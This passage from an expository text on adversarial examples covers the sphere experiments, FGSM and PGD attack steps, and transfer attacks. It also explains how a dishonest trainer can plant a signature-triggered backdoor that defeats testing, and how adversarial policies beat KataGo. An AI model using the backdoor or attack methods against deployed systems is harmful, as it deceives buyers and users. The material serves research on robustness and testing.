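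α₁*z*₁² + α₂*z*₂² + … + α₅₀₀*z*₅₀₀²

and answers "inner" if the total is below 1 and "outer" if it is above. On the inner sphere the squares of the coordinates add up to 1, and on the outer sphere they add up to 1.69. The network is therefore right on every point exactly when each coefficient α lies between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1.

When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, it also made no errors in 20 million random tests, yet more than half of its coefficients were outside the correct range. A random point's length is spread across all directions, so coefficients that are too high cancel out those that are too low, and the total stays on the correct side of 1. An attacker can move the point along the sphere towards a direction whose coefficient is too high until the total passes 1.

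With unlimited training data, the same network learned all the correct coefficients and had no errors left. But when Gilmer and colleagues started it from a perfect solution and kept training it in the usual way, errors appeared within 1,000 steps even though the average loss was still falling. Greater confidence on typical points lowered the average loss, which did not penalise errors that random points almost never hit.

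They also proved that if any classifier on this task gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√*n*, where *n* is now the number of dimensions. In 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1 per cent and 0.21 for one in a million. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and where they could measure the error rate, the distances were all close to the limit. On this task, the only way to move the errors much further from typical points is to make them much rarer.

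### What changes with real images

Photographs have much more structure than points spread evenly over a sphere or drawn from a Gaussian. Neighbouring pixels, for example, tend to have similar colours. Gilmer and colleagues checked how far their limit carries over to such data, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They constructed an imaginary set of errors that covered 1 per cent of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network they trained got 0.7 per cent of digits wrong, and its errors were only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a classifier with a similar error rate whose errors are much further away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

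Human performance is another reason to doubt that any imperfect classifier must have errors close to almost every image. People also mislabel some pictures, but tiny changes seem to affect them much less. The comparison is loose, because researchers usually use people's judgement to decide the right label.

Real classifiers nevertheless show the same gap between random and chosen changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured this gap for many networks, including one that sorts small colour photographs into ten kinds with 94.85 per cent accuracy. They allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. When they changed the values at random, the network kept the right answer 97.64 per cent of the time on photographs it had originally classified correctly. For about nine in ten of these photographs, at least 99 per cent of the random changes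 left the answer correct. When they used an attack to choose the changes, the network got every photograph wrong.

Experiments show that standard image classifiers misclassify some images close to ordinary photographs, but the mathematics of Gaussians and spheres does not prove that every image classifier must. A tester who relied on random changes would have judged this network fairly robust.

### Flaws that no efficient test can find

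Testers can search for failures the way attackers do. This is much better than random testing, and it would have found failures in the network that Zhang and colleagues measured. But a search that finds nothing is weaker than a proof because, as *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out, someone may still find an adversarial example later.

In one situation, researchers can prove that the search will fail. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that pays a dishonest outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell its friends a way to get any loan approved, so it plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer by changing the application very slightly.

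Their first construction uses digital signatures, which are a standard tool of cryptography. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature is infeasible. The company proceeds as follows:

1. It trains an honest model.
2. It adds a check that treats most of each application as a message and some unimportant digits, such as the last few digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature.
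3. If the signature is valid, the model reverses its answer. Otherwise it gives the honest model's answer.

A customer who has bought the trick replaces the unimportant digits with a signature of the rest of the application. The bank's tests will practically never contain a valid signature, so the model does as well on them as a model without the trick. Searching for an application on which the two models give different answers does not help either, because the tester would have to produce a valid signature without the key, which the signature scheme makes infeasible. The 3/*n* bound still holds, because the triggering inputs almost never occur in ordinary use. But the worst case is as bad as it can be, since the company can reverse the answer to any application.

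The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, though much of modern cryptography depends on it. The theorem also assumes that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, since a tester with unlimited time could try every input. The tester must be limited to submitting inputs and seeing the answers, because someone who read the model's code might notice the signature check. Finally, the company must keep its key secret.

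For some simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues extended the result to testers who can do more than query the network. In one kind, the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the second. The dishonest trainer replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern and otherwise follows the normal procedure. If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient tester can tell the difference, even with all the network's values and the training data. They did not prove this for the deep networks developers normally use, whose training changes every layer.

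The theorem is about planted flaws, which the secret key makes hard to find. An honestly trained classifier contains no such key. Its weaknesses are by-products of training, and anyone can look for them with published methods, so the tester has at least as good a chance of finding them as the attacker. The theorem does not imply that these ordinary flaws are hard to detect, and the ease with which researchers find them suggests that many are not. It does show that a model can pass every efficient query-based test and still have inputs on which it fails.

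A buyer who does not trust the trainer therefore needs something other than tests of the finished model. The buyer could demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, but the proof must also cover the source of the random numbers, since those alone can hide a backdoor. Retraining the model a little does not reliably help, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build networks that such retraining leaves unchanged. The buyer could also add random noise to each input several times and average the answers, which cancels the effect of any alteration much smaller than the noise. However, a trainer who knows the noise level in advance can design a backdoor that uses larger alterations.

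## How can a tiny change to an image defeat an accurate classifier?

### The discovery

The classifiers in this section are neural networks, which are models built in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. By 2013 these networks were the best image classifiers available, and most people assumed that a very small change to a picture would not change a good network's answer.

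In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a correctly classified image and a wrong label, and used an optimisation algorithm to search for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network. They made AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

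One small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had a test error of 1.64 per cent, yet changes chosen to fool it, averaging 0.058 per pixel, made it misread every digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable to a person, but about half were still classified correctly.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested how a network could do so well on a test and still have an error next to every test image. The errors might lie in tiny pockets, each extremely unlikely to turn up in a test but scattered densely, much as there is a fraction close to every number. They admitted they did not really know. A year later, two members of the team and a colleague offered a simpler explanation.

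### A one-step attack on a linear classifier

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that even the simplest classifiers have this weakness, and that basic arithmetic explains it in their case.

Take a program that tells a 3 from a 7 in images of 784 pixels, with each pixel *x*ᵢ between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results:

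*s*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₇₈₄*x*₇₈₄ + *b*.

It answers "7" if the score *s* is positive and "3" if it is negative. Now let an attacker change each pixel by some amount ηᵢ, which may be no larger than ε in either direction. The score changes by

*w*₁η₁ + *w*₂η₂ + … + *w*₇₈₄η₇₈₄.

To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker brightens pixels with positive weights and darkens those with negative weights, each by the full ε, so that every term is positive. In symbols, ηᵢ = ε · sign(*w*ᵢ). If there are *n* pixels and the average size of a weight is *m*, the score rises by ε*mn*. Reversing the sign of every change lowers the score by the same amount.

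Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and ε is 0.1. Each pixel then contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the 784 contributions add up to 7.84. (This ignores pixels that are too close to black or white to change by the full amount.) A tester who instead flips a coin to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel by 0.1 gets 784 contributions of 0.01 with random signs. These mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √784 × 0.01 = 0.28.

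The chosen change is therefore 28 times as powerful as a typical random change of the same size. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, here 784, if the weights are of equal size, and smaller if they are not. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the ratio would be 388 with equal weights.

Testing with random changes is therefore very unlikely to reveal this weakness. Suppose the program gives an image a score of 3, which under the usual conversion to probabilities means it is 95 per cent confident that the image is a 7. The attacker can lower the score to −4.84, which means 99 per cent confidence that it is a 3, and a change of 0.04 per pixel would be enough to flip the answer. A random change of 0.1 per pixel would have to lower the score by nearly 11 standard deviations to flip it, which happens less than once in 10²⁶ tries. Stronger noise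 doesn't solve the problem, because a typical random change would need to be 2.8 per pixel to match the attack, and pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this arithmetic on a linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s. It got 1.6 per cent of the original images wrong. With ε = 0.25, the change was visible but the digits were still easy to read, and the error rate rose to 99 per cent.

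For a network with many layers there is no single list of weights. But the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter. Developers use gradients to adjust the model during training. The attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*).

Here ∇ₓ*L* is the list of gradients, one per pixel, and *L* is a smooth version of the loss, because a loss that only counts right and wrong answers has no useful gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation per image, whereas the 2013 attack needed a slow search. With ε = 0.25, a multi-layer network misclassified 89.4 per cent of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. The group also changed the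 answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger photograph classifier, with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record.

They then increased ε along the attack direction and tracked the network's answers. The answers were wrong over long, unbroken ranges of ε, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. The direction of the change is what matters, and a great many directions work if they align closely enough with the gradient.

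### Repeating the step within a limit

For a linear classifier the one-step attack is the best possible. In a network the gradient itself changes as the image moves, so the direction that looked best at the start may be a poor one halfway along. The usual remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a version of this attack standard, under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

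1. Fix the limit ε, and start from a random image in which every pixel is within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If this has taken a pixel further than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. (This is the "projection".)
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. If there is time, start again from another random image and keep the most damaging result.

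Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. The attack can change it to anything from 92 to 108. If the attack starts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing towards a brighter pixel, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel moves back down.

Mądry and colleagues used these settings against networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their larger network classified 95.2 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share it still classified correctly after an attacker altered each photograph within the limit, was 32.7 per cent against the one-step attack, 4.1 per cent against seven steps and 3.5 per cent against twenty. A tester who stopped at one step would have reported that about a third of the photographs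 were safe, although nearly all of those were vulnerable to attacks with more steps.

Any measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed. To see how much better an attack could get, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a handful of images from 100,000 random starting points. The attack ended in many different places, but the losses it reached were all close together. This suggests that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. It doesn't rule out an input with a much higher loss that gradients don't lead to.

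### Attacks made on one network and used on another

An outsider who cannot compute a network's gradients can still attack it with adversarial examples made on another network, a method called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues noticed at the start that this often works, and they tested whether it works only because the networks were trained on the same data. They split the MNIST training images into two disjoint halves, trained separate networks on each half, and made adversarial examples for a network trained on the first half.

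At their original size, these changes made a network trained on the other half of the data wrong only 5.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for random noise of the same strength. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes to an average of 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43 per cent, while random noise of that strength still caused only 2.7 per cent. An attacker may therefore need neither the target network nor its training data, but without them has to make a bigger change.

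Later experiments with larger networks show that an altered image's success in fooling other networks depends a good deal on the method used and on how similar the networks are. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photographs to fool the network ResNet-50, changing each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255, and then showed them to other networks. Like ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, which scan an image for small local patterns. ViT and Swin are transformers, which divide the image into patches and compare them with one another. The table gives the percentage of altered photographs that each network got wrong, including any it would have got wrong without the changes.

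| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Repeated steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| GRA, a stronger gradient attack | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 |

Repeating the step makes the attack almost perfect on ResNet-50 but weaker on every other network, probably because many small steps fit the image to peculiarities of ResNet-50, much as a model can overfit its training data. Momentum, which makes each step follow a running total of past gradients, smooths out some of these peculiarities. The best method in the table fools the other convolutional networks more than four times in five and ViT almost half the time, even though the attacker has had no contact with any of them.

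Making a second network give a particular wrong label is harder than making it give any wrong label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that images made to receive a particular wrong label on one network almost never received that label on another. They had more success attacking several networks at once, reasoning that a change that fools all of them is more likely to fool another. Some of the resulting images also misled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they knew nothing about. Their changes were large, though, typically about 23 steps out of 255 per colour value, and changes of under 2 steps transferred poorly.

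### Is near-linear behaviour the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the vulnerability to linearity. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train, but in a nearly linear function of many inputs, small changes can add up. As evidence, they cited the success of the one-step attack, which would work poorly if networks were strongly non-linear. They also tested an RBF network, a very non-linear kind that responds only to inputs close to certain learned examples. The attack still caused errors on 55.4 per cent of digits, but the network's average confidence in these errors was only 1.2 per cent.

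If small changes add up over many inputs, larger images should need smaller changes per pixel. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports this pattern for real networks. On one set of images, the average squared change needed to fool a classifier fell by a factor of about 15 as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. But other explanations that involve high-dimensional geometry predict much the same pattern.

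Linearity does not explain everything about these attacks. If networks were close to linear over the whole range the attacker may use, repeating the step would gain little, but the accuracy of Mądry's network fell from 32.7 per cent after one step to 3.5 per cent after several. Linearity also explains transfer poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that separately trained networks end up with similar weights, so the same direction of attack works on all of them. There was some support for this on MNIST, where a deep network and a linear classifier gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time when both misread an altered digit. But when Liu and colleagues compared large photograph classifiers, the gradients of different networks were at right angles to each other, as one would expect of unrelated directions, although the boundaries between classes lined up well.

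Many small weights can add up to a large effect, but this arithmetic doesn't answer the more basic question of why training leaves a network so dependent on slight patterns spread over the whole image.

### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the slight patterns that can change a classifier's answer are useful for predicting the label. A classifier is trained only to be accurate, and faint textures that people never notice may predict the label as well as an animal's ears or tail.

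They defined this for a task with two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is 0. It is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

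Their main experiment is clever, and it went like this:

1. Take each training photograph and assign it a wrong class by a fixed rule, for example "cat" for every dog.
2. Make a small adversarial change so that an ordinary trained network gives the photograph this wrong label.
3. Save the altered photograph under the wrong label. To a person it is simply a dog that someone has mislabelled as a cat.
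4. Train a new network from scratch on nothing but these photographs, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

The new network classified 43.7 per cent of real CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, when guessing would give 10 per cent. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one could only have learned that dog shapes are called "cat", and it would have done worse than guessing. The only thing in its training set that connected real cats with the label "cat" was the pattern the attack had added. When the wrong labels were chosen at random instead of by a rule, the network got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training. A little of the 63.3 per cent may come from traces of visible features that the attack also altered, but this does not apply to the 43.7 per cent, because there the visible features consistently matched the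 wrong class.

This also gives a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data will pick up similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled photographs. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these photographs.

For testers, this explanation is more worrying than linearity. If non-robust patterns predict the labels of both training and held-out photographs, relying on them raises a network's score on an ordinary test. Better test scores would then not show that the weakness is going away.

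The experiment shows only that some adversarial examples work through useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite others, built by the researcher Preetum Nakkiran, that contain no such patterns. A new network could learn nothing useful from them, and they did not transfer to other networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns count as useful features, since the experiments extracted them from networks trained in one way.

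### Too many features in too little room

A more recent explanation concerns how networks represent information. In this research, "feature" often means a property, such as fur or a wheel, that the network represents as a direction among the outputs of a layer. A layer with *n* outputs can have only *n* directions at right angles to one another. Networks seem to represent many more than *n* features by letting the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. This works because few features are present in any one image.

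The overlap has a price. If feature *i* is present with strength *a*ᵢ and has direction *v*ᵢ, then reading off feature *j* gives

*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ), summed over all other features *i*.

The sum is interference. Suppose each overlap *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ is 0.05. One unrelated feature at full strength then adds 0.05 to the reading for "cat", which is too little to matter. An attacker who switches on 60 unrelated features at half strength adds 60 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.5, which is more than a real cat would add. As in the linear example, the many small contributions add up because the attacker chose them to push the reading in the same direction.

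Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes the weakness by intervening in both directions. They used toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 internal units and then reconstruct them. Such a network packs in more features when each feature is rarer in the data, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition by changing how often features appeared. They trained 30 networks this way and attacked each with changes of 10 per cent of the typical input size. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable.

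To test the opposite direction, Gorton and Lewis trained the same kinds of network on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. This made the networks more resistant to attack and led them to pack in fewer features for the same data. In one pair that the researchers examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the resistant one.

Gorton and Lewis note two exceptions. Vulnerability fell instead of rising around the point where the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The resistant networks were also often harder to fool than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number, but they have not shown this.

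In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could change the network's resistance to attack and measure superposition, but not the reverse, because nobody has a way to change superposition in such a network directly. They compared versions that had been made resistant to different degrees. As a stand-in for superposition, they measured how badly a second model, designed to separate overlapping features, reconstructed the network's internal values. It reconstructed those of the resistant versions more accurately, which fits the theory but is indirect evidence. In the last stage of the network, images attacked with PGD also activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images, while images attacked in one step activated hardly any more than usual. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is a major factor but accept that there may be others.

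Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, moved from reconstruction to a toy classification task with a known correct answer for every input, including altered ones. When the network had as many internal dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and they closely matched the direction calculated from the overlaps between features. Whether attacks transferred between networks also depended on these overlaps. Networks with different feature arrangements shared only 5 per cent of successful attacks, while networks whose data forced them into nearly the same arrangement shared 98 per cent.

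They conclude that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples but is not necessary. The linear classifier for 3s and 7s has no internal layer where superposition could occur, yet it still fails 99 per cent of the time under attack.

The two newer explanations can both be partly right. If networks are vulnerable because they lack room, one with much more room could keep its features apart and resist attack, but if the cause is faint patterns that really do predict labels, that network would still use them and remain vulnerable. The toy task cannot settle this because its correct answer changes whenever the evidence for a class changes enough, so it contains no faint patterns of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues describe. As of June 2026, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* still lists high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data and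 the properties of networks as candidates for the main cause.

### Is an invisible change an artificial test?

A practical engineer may object that researchers have spent a decade on a problem they invented, because real attackers seldom need their changes to be invisible. Someone who uploads a prohibited picture, for example, wants the filter to pass it and does not mind if it looks odd. Also, few attackers can set the exact value of every pixel that a camera records.

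The objection is right about motives, but removing the size limit makes the classifier easier to fool, because an attacker can still use all the same changes and many more. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random static, none of them designed to fool it. The classifier assigned some digit a probability above one half on 98.35 per cent of them, with an average confidence of 92.8 per cent.

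Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much of the space of possible images a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". They started from random static and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90 per cent confident, then counted the directions in which the resulting images varied. They found about 3,060 directions for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. Real photographs of a class vary in only about 10 to 20, depending on the method of counting. The figure of 3,060 partly reflects the starting points, because static already varies in every direction. Still, it means that almost everywhere in the space there are images the network confidently classifies as cats, so an image of anything else is probably close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such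 directions were more robust to small changes, which suggests that the same problem makes networks vulnerable to small changes and confident about meaningless images.

Static is not a valid input, though, and an attacker may well need a picture that looks normal to people. Attacks with no fixed limit on the size of the change do not always produce one. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework in which people rate how natural such images look, includes an attack that succeeded only 8.1 per cent of the time against a network trained to resist small changes, even with full access to that network. Another attack, prepared on other networks, succeeded 3.6 per cent of the time. Both rates are low, but an attacker may need only one success.

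Researchers keep the size limit mainly because it makes the correct label clear. Two pictures that nobody can tell apart should get the same label, so people don't have to judge each case. This only works if the limit is small. As Mądry and colleagues observe, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly. A fixed limit also defines the set *S* used in the worst-case risk, so researchers can compare networks and attacks under the same conditions.

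The limit excludes most of what a real attacker might do. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values by far more than 8 steps, though hardly anyone would notice. Rotating it, cropping it, changing the lighting or putting a sticker on the object also fall outside the limit. A network that withstands every change of up to 8 steps may fail on any of these. The small-change test can reveal that a network makes errors on images almost identical to ordinary photographs, but a network that passes has shown only that it can handle one narrow kind of attack.

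## How can weak players beat superhuman Go programs?

A Go program receives only legal moves, so an attacker cannot alter its input the way they can alter the pixels of an image. A program that loses has therefore failed at the task its developers built it for, which makes Go a stricter test of the strong claim than image classification.

### Groups, liberties and passing

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black goes first, and White gets extra points to compensate, 6.5 in the experiments below. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them.

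Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so capturing it takes four enemy stones. A large group may have dozens of liberties.

A group that encloses two separate empty points cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both and a stone placed on either one would have no liberties. Players call a group alive if it can reach such a position and dead if its owner cannot save it. They usually leave dead stones on the board, because capturing them takes moves that are worth more elsewhere.

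A player may also pass instead of placing a stone. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who holds more of the board wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, contains a neural network with two main outputs. One, usually called the policy network, makes a quick guess at the best move by giving each legal move a probability. The other, the value network, estimates the chance of winning from a given position.

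KataGo can simply play a move that the policy network favours, but it plays much better if it searches first. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time:

1. Start from the current position and follow the most promising move at each step, until the path leaves the tree.
2. Add the new position to the tree and evaluate it with the network.
3. Use the result to update the average value of every position along the path.

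Each round counts as one visit. At KataGo's own turns, the most promising move is the one with the highest value of

*V* + α · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *V* is the average value of the positions examined after the move, *P* is the probability the policy network gives the move, *n* is the number of visits to the move, and *N* is the total number of visits to all moves from this position. The constant α sets how much the search explores. At the opponent's turns, the search picks the best move for the opponent in the same way. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the move it has visited most.

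In an invented example, α is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. One move has a policy probability of 0.6, an average value of 0.60 and 89 visits, so it scores 0.60 + 0.6 × 10/90 = 0.67. Another has a probability of 0.1, an average value of 0.50 and only 4 visits, so it scores 0.50 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.70, and the search tries it next. A move with a probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of at most 0.01 at this point, so the search may not try it for a long time. Search can therefore correct the network's mistakes, but it uses the same network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions.

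KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusts the policy network towards the moves the search rated best, and the value network towards the games' actual results. Wang and colleagues attacked a version trained on about 57 million such games. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and better than every human with 128 or more search visits.

### Training an opponent for one program

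Wang and colleagues trained their adversary in much the same way as KataGo, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It trained only on the positions from its own turns. If it had also trained on KataGo's turns, it would have learned to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's search also had to change. A program that plays against itself can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies, but the adversary's network predicts KataGo's moves poorly. So whenever the adversary's search reached a position where KataGo would move, it sampled a move from KataGo's policy network. This models KataGo well when it plays without search, but underestimates KataGo's strength when it does search. A more exact version runs KataGo's full search at each of these positions, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

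Wang and colleagues started the adversary's network with random values instead of copying KataGo's, hoping that it would learn to exploit weaknesses in KataGo rather than become another strong player. But a random player loses every game to KataGo and learns little about how to improve. They therefore first trained the adversary against old, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough. The adversary's network was also small, and one evaluation took about a 48th of the computation that KataGo's network needed.

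A high win rate alone would not have shown a flaw in KataGo, because a stronger program would also win most games. Wang and colleagues therefore also tracked how much compute they used to train their adversary, and checked whether players much weaker than KataGo could beat the adversary.

### The passing attack

Training the first adversary took about 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search.

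The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was much stronger. A human would call the scattered stones dead. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer rules used, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones, and the software removes dead stones only from areas that the opposing player could hold without playing another move. The scattered stones stayed on the board, so most of KataGo's empty area counted for neither player, and the adversary won with its corner.

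In a separate set of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points one move before it lost by 86.

Some people object that this exploits a scoring rule and has little to do with Go. When two people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them, and by that standard KataGo had won easily. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules, received them as input, and had its optional features for human-style passing switched off. That is a fair answer, because KataGo did lose the game it was set to play. But the attack shows little about how well KataGo judges which stones can survive, and it is fragile. When KataGo made just 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to about 15 per cent, and at 32 visits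 it could no longer win. Wang and colleagues also wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it still has a legal move outside its own secure territory. Against the patched KataGo, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program. They trained it in 28 stages, starting against a very early version of KataGo, working up to the strongest one, and then increasing that version's search step by step to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary wins by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones, so they call it the cyclic adversary. Captured stones count under any version of the rules, so the objection to the passing attack does not apply.

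The table shows how this adversary did when it made 600 visits per move itself.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The results without the patch show that the patch did not create the weakness. The last two rows come from only 50 games each, so the true win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 84 per cent. Even 58 per cent would be remarkable, because at that setting KataGo examined over 16,000 times as many positions per move as the adversary did. A powerful home computer would need more than an hour for each move.

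Training the adversary took 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo, and an earlier version trained with 7.6 per cent as much won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. This is a lot of computation, but much less than it would have taken to train a new program of KataGo's strength with the same methods.

The games tend to be decided by large margins. *Cyclic attack*, a page of game records on the project's website, lists ten games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. It gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it loses heavily if the trap fails.

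More search helps KataGo. Wang and colleagues examined the last winnable position in each of ten games that KataGo had lost. With the original 1,600 visits, it chose a losing move in all ten, but with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight. But the adversary had trained against KataGo with a lot of search, and its later traps were deeper. When KataGo searched more, its decisive mistake came about two moves earlier on average, so it had to search further ahead to find the capture. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

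### One game from start to finish

The team's Go expert annotated a game in which KataGo played black with the passing patch and 1,600 visits per move. The adversary, playing white, opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 per cent before move 10. A strong human would also have preferred black's position.

At move 20, white started building a small group in one quarter of the board. The group was soon dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, white mostly played close to the edge and left the centre to black. The expert suspects that this set up the trap, because KataGo often leaves moves unanswered in areas where it is already strong.

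At move 74, white began to surround the black stones that had surrounded the small white group. Those black stones now formed a closed ring, with white's "dead" stones inside and a growing wall of white stones outside.

For more than 100 moves, KataGo, playing black, could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The expert thought the moves were so simple that someone who had played for only a few months might have found them. KataGo played elsewhere until white's move 189 cut off the last escape, and black never recovered in the remaining 109 moves.

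In games like this, KataGo's value network usually estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

### Why a ring of stones causes the mistake

David Wu offered an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional. Each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a distant liberty has to travel across the board one point per layer.

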